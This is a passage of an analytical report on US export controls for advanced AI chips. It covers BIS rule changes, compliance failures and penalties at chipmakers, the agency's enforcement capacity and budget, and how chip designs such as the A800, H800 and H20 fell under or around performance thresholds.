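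BIS responded in October 2023 by merging some of the new ECCNs into older ones, dropping others and explaining more clearly what Americans could still do, but it also added license requirements. Six months later it issued corrections that changed some technical limits again and restored restrictions on items that the earlier rules had excluded or left out. A company could therefore have legally shipped such an item without a license in March 2024 but not in May.

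BIS published two rules on the same day in October 2023, and Cinelli cites the one on chipmaking equipment. Her case study therefore covers companies that sell this equipment at least as much as companies that sell AI chips. Each correction required both groups to reclassify products and retrain staff.

BIS had reason to act quickly, because Chinese buyers could have stocked up if it had spent a year consulting on a draft. Alan Estevez, who ran the agency at the time, said that the threat called for swift action, and Cinelli herself calls this understandable. Critics who complain that a rule is vague also can't easily object when BIS clarifies it. Cinelli's criticism still holds for reversals, where a company did what the rule said and then had to undo it.

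### Weak effort at four chipmakers

Difficult rules don't explain every failure of export controls. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, a September 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined Analog Devices, Intel, Texas Instruments and AMD, whose chips investigators had repeatedly found in Russian weapons. The report isn't about AI chips, and most of the chips found in the weapons are ordinary components that pass through distributors.

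In early 2024 BIS gave each company some customs data and asked it to compare them with its sales records. All four found customers or distributors who might be supplying Russia, and took steps to end those sales. The staff pointed out that similar data had been available since June 2023 from a research institute in Kyiv and from commercial screening services. AMD later ran a special report with risk-analysis software and found 11 more suspicious companies.

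Texas Instruments used that kind of software only after a customer's name had already matched a list, and even then not always. People who bought chips on its website didn't have to name the final user, but only tick a box to confirm that the chips weren't for a military. When BIS asked about one buyer who seemed to be supplying Russia, the company could offer only the ticked box. Two days before publication, it told the subcommittee that it also screened customers against another database. The staff noted that this database had become available only that year, and they couldn't tell at what stage the company used it or whether it checked every customer.

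The companies were also slow to help investigators trace chips. Conflict Armament Research, a group that examines captured weapons, sends manufacturers the markings on a chip and asks who bought it. Texas Instruments had received more than 100 requests since August 2022 and had answered none by July 2024. Analog Devices had not engaged with any of its 20 requests by March 2024, and later said it contacted the group after learning that the US government trusted the group. AMD took three to four months to answer. Intel took one to 14 months, and in one case only referred the group to the public list of distributors on its website.

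None of the four companies audited its whole export control program every year, or all of its distributors. Their combined exports to Kazakhstan were more than 550 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. The staff saw few explanations for the surge other than the war, though exports to a small market can multiply quickly from a low base.

The subcommittee's chair went further than his staff, saying in *Chair Blumenthal Opening Statement* (Blumenthal, 2024) that the manufacturers were "objectively and consciously failing" to keep their technology from Russia. The staff's report supports the charge that they failed and shows that they left useful tools unused, but it doesn't show that managers knew that particular sales would end up in Russia.

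Much of what the staff criticized was also legal. The EAR does not require companies to answer a private group's trace requests, and the report says that some companies did "the bare minimum required by law". In December 2024, a second report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS did not specify what a compliance program must contain or require outside review of it. The regulations can therefore require companies to make very difficult judgments in some areas while requiring almost nothing in others.

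AI chip sellers have less excuse for cursory checks on buyers than distributors of cheap components do. An hour of research would wipe out the profit on a component that sells for a few dollars. An eight-chip AI server sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars, so its seller can easily afford a few phone calls and a site visit.

### Seagate's reading of the rules

Seagate makes hard drives, but the rule it broke works much like the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote it in August 2020 to cut off supplies to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company it had put on the Entity List in 2019. *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (BIS, 2023) sets out the rule's two tests. A foreign-made item needed a license if the seller knew a listed Huawei company was party to the deal, and if the plant that made the item,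 or a major component of that plant, was itself the direct product of certain US technology or software.

The first test was easy because Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei. The second was much harder because a hard drive's parts come from several factories full of specialized machines, and Seagate had to know which machines counted and what technology had gone into making them. Seagate looked only at the last stage of manufacturing and concluded its drives were outside the rule. BIS said a company had to examine the entire process.

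Seagate was one of only three companies that made hard drives. The other two stopped selling them to Huawei, but Seagate announced in September 2020 that it would continue. Over the next year it supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, in what BIS counted as 429 violations. In April 2023 Seagate settled, agreeing to pay $300 million and undergo several years of audits. The settlement also included a suspended five-year denial of export privileges, which BIS could bring into force if Seagate broke the terms.

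Simpson Thacher's *BIS Imposes $300M Fine, Largest Penalty Ever, Against Seagate* (2023) describes these rules as complex, and Seagate said when it settled that it had believed its sales were lawful. Its openness about the sales supports that, since companies that know they are breaking the law don't usually announce it. Its rivals' decision to stop selling doesn't prove that the rule was clear, because a company may stop when it is unsure and afraid of a fine.

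However, Seagate had a strong financial interest in its reading. After its rivals withdrew, it became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives, and it signed a three-year agreement that gave it priority over Huawei's other suppliers. During 2021 it extended Huawei more than $1 billion in credit, which let Huawei buy more drives. Seagate should have recognized from its rivals' withdrawal that its reading was in doubt, but the withdrawal also made that reading more profitable.

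An outsider can't see what Seagate's managers believed, but a company's actions when it doubts whether a sale is legal are better evidence. It can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, or apply for a license and hold the goods until BIS answers. A company that keeps shipping on its own lawyers' reading of the rules while sales grow has at least chosen to risk that the reading is wrong.

BIS could fine Seagate without establishing whether the company had acted honestly, which prosecutors would have had to establish in a criminal trial. The fine was about 14 percent of the legal maximum and, by BIS's estimate, more than twice the net profit from the sales. If a fine is exactly twice the profit, a company can still expect to come out ahead on average if it thinks BIS will catch it less than half the time.

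### A rule that stayed on the books

Companies had a different problem from May 2025 to November 2026, when the AI Diffusion Rule was in the regulations but BIS was not enforcing it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the rule had moved the license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which dated from November 2023, to another section of the EAR for the stronger ".a" chips. When BIS said it wouldn't enforce the rule's new requirements, some companies wondered whether that included this older one.

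Under the generous reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a license for the weaker ".b" chips but not for H100s, because BIS had not moved the requirement for the ".b" chips. That absurd result should have made a careful lawyer suspicious. Still, even specialists disagreed about what BIS had done. In early 2026 Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS had "issued and then rescinded" the rule, while Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* stressed that the announcement was not a formal rescission and attributed the risk of accidental violations to "industry-wide confusion."

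BIS took a year to clear this up. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On Sunday, May 31, BIS issued guidance that the old requirement had applied all along. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials then argued over whether their policy had left a gap and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The article doesn't give the number of chips involved.

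Under the guidance, data center operators acting in good faith could keep using the chips they had until further notice. BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations. Under a 2023 policy that Cinelli describes, staying silent about a known violation can count against a company in a later case. A distributor that had relied on the generous reading now had to choose between reporting itself and hoping that BIS wouldn't investigate. BIS could still seek a civil fine, but a criminal case would be difficult if government officials had disagreed about what the policy meant.

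### Old deals under a new rule

The November 2026 rule removed the Diffusion Rule and started a dispute over whether earlier deals were lawful. Before the November rule took effect, Chinese companies rented large numbers of American chips in foreign data centers. If those rentals were unlawful, the chips' suppliers could face penalties for past sales. Otherwise, the data center operators' only concern is the new license deadline.

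Wiley argues in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that export controls did not bar this kind of remote access, since in 2014 BIS had reaffirmed its 2009 opinion on rented computing power. Companies could read both opinions and plan accordingly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It writes in the rule that exporters already needed a license to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. Whether a sale needed a license could depend on how broadly one reads "for". Suppose an operator in Malaysia bought 5,000 chips in 2025 to serve one customer, a Chinese AI developer. The operator owned the chips and kept them in its building, so on a narrow reading it was the buyer and the old opinions covered the rental. On a broad reading, the seller had supplied the chips for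 the Chinese developer and needed a license.

The narrow reading seems stronger when an ordinary cloud provider serves many customers than when the Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and took the whole building. The opinions dealt with selling computing power and don't obviously protect someone who ships hardware under an arrangement like that. Companies that want an official answer may also have trouble finding the right person to ask. The rule sends questions to two BIS officials, although BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

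### What compliance costs, and who profits

Cinelli says the costs of compliance are high for companies and the government, while the Senate staff called better compliance "readily doable and affordable", but neither gives figures. The staff compared it to existing practice, since banks already screen for money laundering and many companies have programs to prevent bribery abroad. BIS's official paperwork estimates put a license application at roughly half an hour. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but it can't include much of the work of finding out who a data center's tenants are.

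There is little evidence on how compliance costs differ between large and small companies, but simple arithmetic suggests that they are a heavier burden for small ones. Suppose that keeping up with the rules takes one specialist who costs $300,000 a year. That is 3 percent of revenue for a reseller with $10 million in sales, and 0.003 percent for a manufacturer with $10 billion. The real gap is probably smaller because a manufacturer has more products and customers to check. A small company can also refuse all foreign orders to avoid breaking the rules, but it then loses lawful business. Money doesn't guarantee good compliance, since the four companies the Senate examined were among the largest chipmakers in the country.

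The industry often mixes complaints about complexity with complaints about strictness. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* reports on comments that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, sent to BIS in April 2025. The group objected to the rule's design, saying it could count the same wafers and dies several times against countries' limits as they moved between factories. It also objected to how much the rule restricted, saying that the limits would push buyers toward foreign suppliers and that more than 20 NATO allies were outside the favored tier. The association would have opposed a flat worldwide ban, even though such a ban would have been far simpler.

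Companies can also profit when the rules are narrow or checks are weak. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that the leading makers of chipmaking equipment each more than doubled the share of their worldwide revenue from Chinese state-owned companies between 2022 and 2024. US rules barred some equipment only for particular Chinese companies, so other companies could buy it in their place until BIS restricted them too. Many of these sales were lawful, so they are better evidence that companies profit from narrow rules than that they skimp on checks. The sales also give sellers a reason to resist a broader rule, even one that would be easier to follow.

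## What the rules demand of the enforcement agency

An exporter has to decide whether one sale is lawful, but BIS has to find the unlawful sales among all the others and prove the violations, often years later and with evidence in another country. Suppose the California server maker got its license and delivered the 100 servers to Malaysia. A year later, a former employee of the data center operator tells BIS that 40 of the servers have gone to Shenzhen.

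Much of what the public knows about how BIS handles such a tip comes from the December 2024 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Over 15 months, the subcommittee's Democratic majority staff read thousands of pages of documents from BIS and four chipmakers, questioned current and former officials, and had BIS demonstrate its computer systems in person. The inquiry focused mainly on ordinary chips reaching Russia, but BIS uses the same officers and computers to enforce the AI chip controls.

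### Checking the tip against the files

An analyst would start with the export filing, which the exporter must submit electronically before the goods leave the United States. The filing would confirm that 100 servers went to the operator, but it couldn't show whether they stayed there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS's records add up past shipments and don't track what a site holds now. BIS requires inventory logs from data centers in a special pre-approval program, but its general recordkeeping rules don't mention such logs.

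The analyst would then look for the operator in BIS's own databases, which date from 2006. When the Senate staff saw the licensing database in August 2024, users could search for only one company at a time. Some fields needed an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company entered as "Incorporated". To get a complete answer, several analysts ran overlapping searches and merged the results in spreadsheets. The investigators' case system couldn't search the text inside documents, so agents had to open every file. It also didn't accept Excel files.

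CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* had already described these problems in 2022, when BIS staff estimated that they spent about 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it. BIS told the subcommittee that modern systems would cost about $100 million. According to Avellar and Grunewald, outdated technology was still one of the main obstacles to BIS's checks in July 2026.

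### The inspection abroad

If the tip looks credible, BIS can send an officer to Malaysia for an end-use check. The officer visits the operator to see whether it is a genuine business, received the servers and still has them. BIS then rates the result favorable, unfavorable (it found a violation or a false statement) or unverified (it couldn't tell). About a quarter of checks are rated unfavorable or unverified.

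BIS can act on an empty rack even without proof of who moved the servers. It can put the operator on a watch list that flags future license applications, or on the public Unverified List. It can also propose the operator for the Entity List, which requires only a reasonable belief that a party is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activity against US interests. BIS can therefore cut off a foreign buyer on much weaker evidence than it would need to fine one.

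A full rack doesn't rule out smuggling either. In a 2026 indictment involving servers made by Super Micro, prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors bring a list of the expected serial numbers and check that the machines run.

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks on all kinds of controlled products in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of all the checks. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each did roughly 135 checks over the year on average.

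Some countries are outside any officer's area. BIS sends pairs of agents there to do 25 to 30 checks in a week, but it could afford to visit each country only every two or three years. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 it did five Russia-related checks in Armenia and none in Georgia. Exports to Armenia from the four chipmakers in the Senate inquiry were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021.

### Fine or prosecution

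If the evidence is sound, the government has to choose between a fine and a prosecution. When a company reports its own violation, BIS assigns an agent and one of its lawyers to a potentially serious case, and a Justice Department lawyer joins them for the most serious, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher penalties, other measures seek to incentivize export compliance*. BIS can win a civil case by convincing an administrative law judge that a violation more likely than not took place, but prosecutors in a criminal trial have to prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the violation took place and was willful.

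The proof required depends on the rule. If an operator itself sent 40 servers to Shenzhen, BIS needs to show what they were, that they went to China and that no license covered the move. Shipping papers and a datasheet might be enough.

Suppose the servers never left Malaysia, but the seller shipped more to the same site while the operator was renting too much computing power to a Chinese-owned tenant. To prove that the seller broke the data center rule, BIS would have to establish the facts about tenants, networks and programs that the seller had trouble finding out, and then prove that the seller knew enough of them at the time of the sale. Most of the evidence would be in the operator's contracts and network records in Malaysia.

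Alan Estevez, the former head of BIS, preferred simpler controls. In Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement, compliance, regulatory efforts reflect expanded role for BIS*, he describes clear lines based on technical capability as more durable and effective than focusing on particular companies and case-by-case reviews. He was defending his own agency's rules, but the difference in what BIS must prove under each approach supports his view.

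A complicated rule can still be easy to enforce against a company that keeps good records. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains why Applied Materials paid $252 million. After BIS put a customer on the Entity List, the company moved some assembly and testing to South Korea. Its compliance staff then decided that this work made the equipment foreign, but they relied on a test from import law that isn't in the EAR. BIS had to prove only that the equipment was American and went to the customer without a license, not that the company acted in bad faith.

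Bosch, the German engineering company, made a mistake similar to Seagate's in applying the foreign direct product rule. BIS found that Bosch's small team for US export controls lacked the expertise to deal with the rule, and fined the company about $36 million. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing Bosch's self-reporting and cooperation, not the difficulty of the rule.

### What each seller knew

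Proof gets harder when several parties handle the goods. For example, the operator might sell the 40 servers to a Malaysian trading company, which sells them to a broker in Hong Kong, who sends them on to Shenzhen. Prosecutors would then have to show separately what each of the three knew.

Since November 19, 2026, the operator has needed a license even to sell the servers inside Malaysia, so BIS can fine it for selling without one and doesn't have to prove that it knew the servers would go on to Shenzhen. Before that date, BIS would have had to prove that it knew. The trading company also needed a license under the country rule to ship to Hong Kong, so BIS doesn't have to prove what that company knew either.

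But both companies are abroad. BIS can impose a fine on a foreign company, but a trading company with no assets can close. A criminal case requires an arrest, and usually extradition. Avellar and Grunewald add that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation from the companies' governments, because investigators need company records and sometimes access to the site.

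The government can act against the server maker in California much more easily, but that company had a license for its own sale. It is responsible for the resale only if it knew, in the EAR's broad sense, that the operator would divert the servers. The same is true of Nvidia, one step further up the supply chain. The government's legal case is therefore strongest against the companies that are hardest for it to punish.

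BIS can narrow this gap by warning exporters. After a bad end-use check, its agents visit the American exporter to find out what it knew about the buyer. If the exporter was innocent, they tell it what happened, so that it can't claim ignorance if it sells to the same buyer again. One official called this trying to "knowledge them up". The method works less well when smugglers set up a new company for each order, since a warning about one company may not make the exporter suspicious of the next.

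Until at least 2024, BIS made little use of the broad definition of knowledge. It admitted to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it had never brought a case based on awareness of a high probability. The subcommittee's staff wanted BIS to start with companies that see red flags, don't investigate and make a sale that ends in diversion. They pointed to foreign bribery law, where prosecutors' use of a similar definition and much bigger fines pushed companies to build serious compliance programs.

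That comparison is imperfect because a company that bribes through an agent chose the agent and pays him to act for it, while a reseller is a customer with its own business. Ignorance is therefore more believable from a company that sells to a reseller, though it becomes less believable when the reseller orders a thousand AI servers and has no data center.

BIS came closer to what the staff wanted in July 2025, in its case against Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers had spotted the connection and worked to drop the customer, but Cadence still sold to a related company afterward. Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

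In the Cadence case, the company's lawyers did what a compliance department should do, and their work became evidence of what the company knew. A company that never investigated would have left less evidence. The knowledge standard therefore gives companies a reason not to investigate, unless BIS also charges those that avoid learning the facts.

### Arguments about vagueness in court

A defendant who says that a rule was unclear can argue that the law is too vague to enforce, or that he misread it and so didn't break it willfully. The jury decides the second argument. The requirement to prove willfulness also weakens the vagueness argument, because American courts have long held that a vague law is less unfair if prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew he was breaking it.

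No published ruling seems to have thrown out an AI chip case because the rules were vague. The nearest decisions concern other goods or other laws:

- Huawei argued that its US indictment was overly vague. Judge Ann Donnelly refused to dismiss 13 of the 16 charges, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025). The charges covered trade secrets, bank fraud and business with Iran, not chip controls. A jury convicted the company on 10 of 12 counts in November 2026, as Frank (2026), in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*, reports, and Huawei said it would appeal.
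- In U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Bence Horvath*, a man accused of trying to send radios to Russia without a license argued that the indictment didn't describe a crime. The judge let the case go ahead.

Companies usually settle with BIS rather than test the chip rules in court. Seagate, Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch all settled, so no judge decided whether their readings of the rules were reasonable. A company that needs BIS licenses every month has good reason not to fight the agency, even if its legal argument is sound.

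In December 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against two businessmen in a Houston case over $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Hours later, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Lawyers for one of the men argued that records of Trump's discussions might help prove their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over internal White House communications and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they didn't.

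The judge withdrew his order for White House records on June 15, 2026, and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The prosecutors' legal argument is strong because the shipments were unlicensed when they took place in 2025. A jury may still wonder how dangerous the sales were if the president approved similar ones a few months later. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, suggested having a Commerce Department licensing officer testify that the president's comments hadn't changed the rules.

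### Budget, staff and licensing

CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* reported in 2024 that BIS had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million a year to police hundreds of technologies, of which semiconductors were only one. President Trump signed a budget increase for fiscal 2026 on January 23, 2026 (McPherson, 2026), which brought the total to $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

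The administration then asked for almost twice as much for fiscal 2027. The enforcement figures below are from *FY27 BIS Budget*, the July testimony of BIS's current head, Kessler (2026). The latest staff total is from *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, and the requested total is from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*.

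| | Latest figure | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million (fiscal 2026) | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million (fiscal 2026) | $301 million |
| Total positions | 585 (fiscal 2024) | 1,077 |
| Enforcement positions | 299 (July 2026) | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 (July 2026) | 65 |

The enforcement positions include analysts as well as agents. The request would add 290 agents, along with 38 engineers who could classify products and testify about them in criminal trials.

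Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The House bill would give BIS the full $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither seems to have become law, and on December 7, Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, reported that lawmakers still had no deal to fund the government beyond December 11. Temporary funding laws usually keep an agency's funding near the previous year's level, which makes it hard to hire hundreds of people.

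Licensing occupies a large share of BIS's staff. The agency processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, compared with 60 days in 2024. The legal benchmark is 90 days. A 43-day government shutdown accounts for some of the delay. The average covers only the applications that BIS finished, so it doesn't measure the size of the backlog. It also combines chips with every other controlled product, and a disputed chip sale could take far longer than 62 days.

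The other departments that review license applications don't always see the whole file. GAO found that BIS kept relevant information in several classified and unclassified systems that reviewers couldn't easily use. Their officials also said that BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Losing a condition can matter a great deal for enforcement, because it is much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to keep servers at one address than that it planned to smuggle them.

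### Why enforcement has been weak

Officials most often cite a shortage of staff. Kessler told Congress that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was asking for money, but the small number of inspections and the variety of the work support his claim. BIS's list of convictions for fiscal 2025 includes people who sent guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a machine tool to Russia. A former official told House staff that BIS had only one employee proficient in Mandarin when they worked there.

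BIS's budget history is less clear than its supporters suggest. The Senate staff wrote that funding for core export control work had been roughly flat since 2010 after inflation, while GAO found that BIS's whole budget grew 52 percent after inflation between 2013 and 2024. Both can be right, because more than half of the positions BIS added went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. Enforcement positions still rose from 171 to 247, while licensing positions rose only from 217 to 218 as the licensing workload roughly doubled. About 9 percent of all positions were vacant in 2024. BIS had no long-term workforce plan, so nobody could say confidently how many agents it needed.

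Poor data is cheaper to fix than a shortage of analysts. If better software cut the share of time analysts spend searching from 80 percent to 50, the share left for analysis would rise from 20 percent to 50. To get the same gain without the software, BIS would have to hire three more analysts for every two it has. The 80 percent figure is an estimate by BIS staff, but Senate staff saw the slow searches firsthand. Better software would help less with evidence that BIS doesn't collect, such as which chips a data center in Malaysia holds today.

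Neither shortage explains why BIS left some of its powers unused. It didn't need a bigger budget to require basic compliance programs or to charge a company with ignoring a high probability of diversion. Between fiscal 2022 and May 2024, it reviewed the compliance programs of only four semiconductor-related companies. When the subcommittee asked the chipmakers for records, BIS worried that the request would discourage them from cooperating voluntarily. BIS argued that voluntary cooperation let it act faster than new regulations would, and the companies did respond quickly to specific requests. But depending on their cooperation gives BIS a reason to avoid punishing them.

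Political reluctance has taken a different form since 2025. The administration has been willing to fine companies but has held back on new restrictions that might upset talks with China. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, yet BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal and added nobody to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. Gibson Dunn (2025) reported that the White House budget office was also blocking $20 million of BIS's money in spring 2025, and that most of BIS's senior leaders had been forced into early retirement.

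BIS's record fines are a poor measure of how much diversion it stops. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal 2025, BIS imposed about $108 million in civil penalties in 53 cases, but $95 million of that came from Cadence, and the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. An agent who spends a year tracing servers through three shell companies may bring in no fines, although that work could matter more for the chip controls than a large settlement over old sales.

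The evidence that BIS has too many rules to enforce is more indirect. Its staff answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15 percent more than the year before, though some of that increase may reflect fear of fines. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes the Commerce Department as engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. Almost all of the increase in the 2027 request is also for enforcement instead of help with licensing, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More guards, no guides*. If BIS adds agents but keeps the same rules, there could be more cases like Bosch's, in which BIS punishes a company that misread the law and then reported itself.

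BIS has won civil cases despite the complexity of the rules, and simplifying them wouldn't provide the Mandarin speakers or searchable database it lacks. Simpler rules would help most where BIS now has to prove what a seller knew about a distant buyer. The license requirement for sales within Malaysia removes that burden in the operator's case, but it also gives BIS more applications to process.

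## Lawful ways around the rules

BIS can't punish a sale that its rules allow, no matter how many agents it has. Since 2022, Chinese companies have lawfully obtained much of the computing power that the controls were meant to deny them. They have bought chips that fell just outside the thresholds, bought through subsidiaries abroad, and rented chips. BIS eventually responded to each route, usually by adding a condition that every exporter now has to check.

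### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800, on the measure that BIS later refined into TPP, and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Interconnect speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

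Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip at the time, reached both limits. Reducing either figure below its limit would exempt the chip, so Nvidia cut the interconnect speed to 400 GB/s without changing the processing performance and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100 to make the H800. CSIS lists the H800's interconnect speed as 300 GB/s and other published specifications list 400 GB/s, both well under the limit.

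| Chip | TPP | Interconnect speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 300 or 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H800 scored more than three times the rule's processing threshold but was still legal to sell to China. Its slower connections made large training runs less efficient, but engineers could partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips communicated less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

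CSIS argues that BIS relied too heavily on interconnect speed. A manufacturer could understate that speed, or sell a chip that let the buyer raise it later. BIS also underestimated how much a developer could do with a larger number of weaker chips.

### Why BIS added performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect limit, which brought the A800 and H800 under control because both have a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800. Even the agency's explanation was hard to follow. It replied to one comment that it "retains this parameter", but the new text of 3A090 contains no interconnect limit.

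A limit on processing power alone would have been easy to avoid. A manufacturer could have split the H100's design into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, which is below the 4,800 limit. A buyer could then have connected four of them to get the processing power of one H100. The performance density limit prevents this. Each small chip would have a quarter of the H100's TPP on a quarter of its area, so its density would still be about 19.4, far above the 5.92 at which 3A090.a applies to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

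The same revision gave exporters more thresholds to check but made the calculation clearer. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule didn't define an "operation", so they couldn't be sure how to count a chip's operations per second. BIS replaced the old measure with the TPP formula and defined its terms.

BIS also created a lower tier, 3A090.b, for weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* calls this a "gray zone". Sellers had to notify BIS before shipping these chips to China and wait up to 25 days for an answer. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with about 200 license applications from the rule's other changes.

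Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned chipmakers not to design around the new limits. If they did so with a chip that could be used for AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But the A800 had been on the market for almost a year before BIS restricted it, and the next such chip went unrestricted for longer.

### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,368. One test for the lower tier starts at 2,400, so the H20 fell about 1.3 percent short. The other test covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia based the H20 on the H100's design with much of the processing power disabled. If its die was the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimeters, its density was about 2.9. Disabling circuits wastes some silicon, but it lowers both TPP and density because the die stays the same size, so a manufacturer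 can stay under both limits.

The H20 therefore didn't even require a notification. It had only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so it was a poor choice for training large models. But it was well suited to running them, because its memory was faster than the H100's and a language model has to read a lot of data from memory for each piece of text it produces. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, and CSIS lists memory bandwidth as a technical gap in the 2023 rule. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, but H20s with that memory already built in remained legal.

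BIS stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 without changing any published threshold. It privately told Nvidia that these sales now needed a license. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and related commitments. The requirement made interconnect speed a test again, but only for companies that BIS had notified.

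A private letter works faster than a new rule and gives other manufacturers less information to design around. But an exporter can't find the requirement by reading the regulations. Anyone who calculated the H20's TPP and density correctly would have concluded that 3A090 didn't cover it.

In August 2025 the administration agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

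### The terms for the H200

By January 2026, Nvidia had been designing chips to fit BIS's limits for three years. That month, nine months after stopping H20 sales, BIS opened the way for sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. To get case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names AMD's MI325X alongside the H200, and by AMD's published figures the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS therefore seems to have set a limit to fit existing chips.

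Several of the conditions would make it hard to repeat what Nvidia did with the A800 and H20:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Under the 50 percent cap, a chip made only for China would have a limit of zero, because it has no US sales.
- The seller must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, including their interconnect speed, which makes it harder to understate a specification.

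These conditions add work, but they are clearly connected to earlier avoidance. Others aren't, such as the requirement that exports not delay American customers' orders, which protects the domestic supply of chips but doesn't stop buyers from getting around the controls.

The terms for H200s apply only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for companies headquartered in China but operating elsewhere. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

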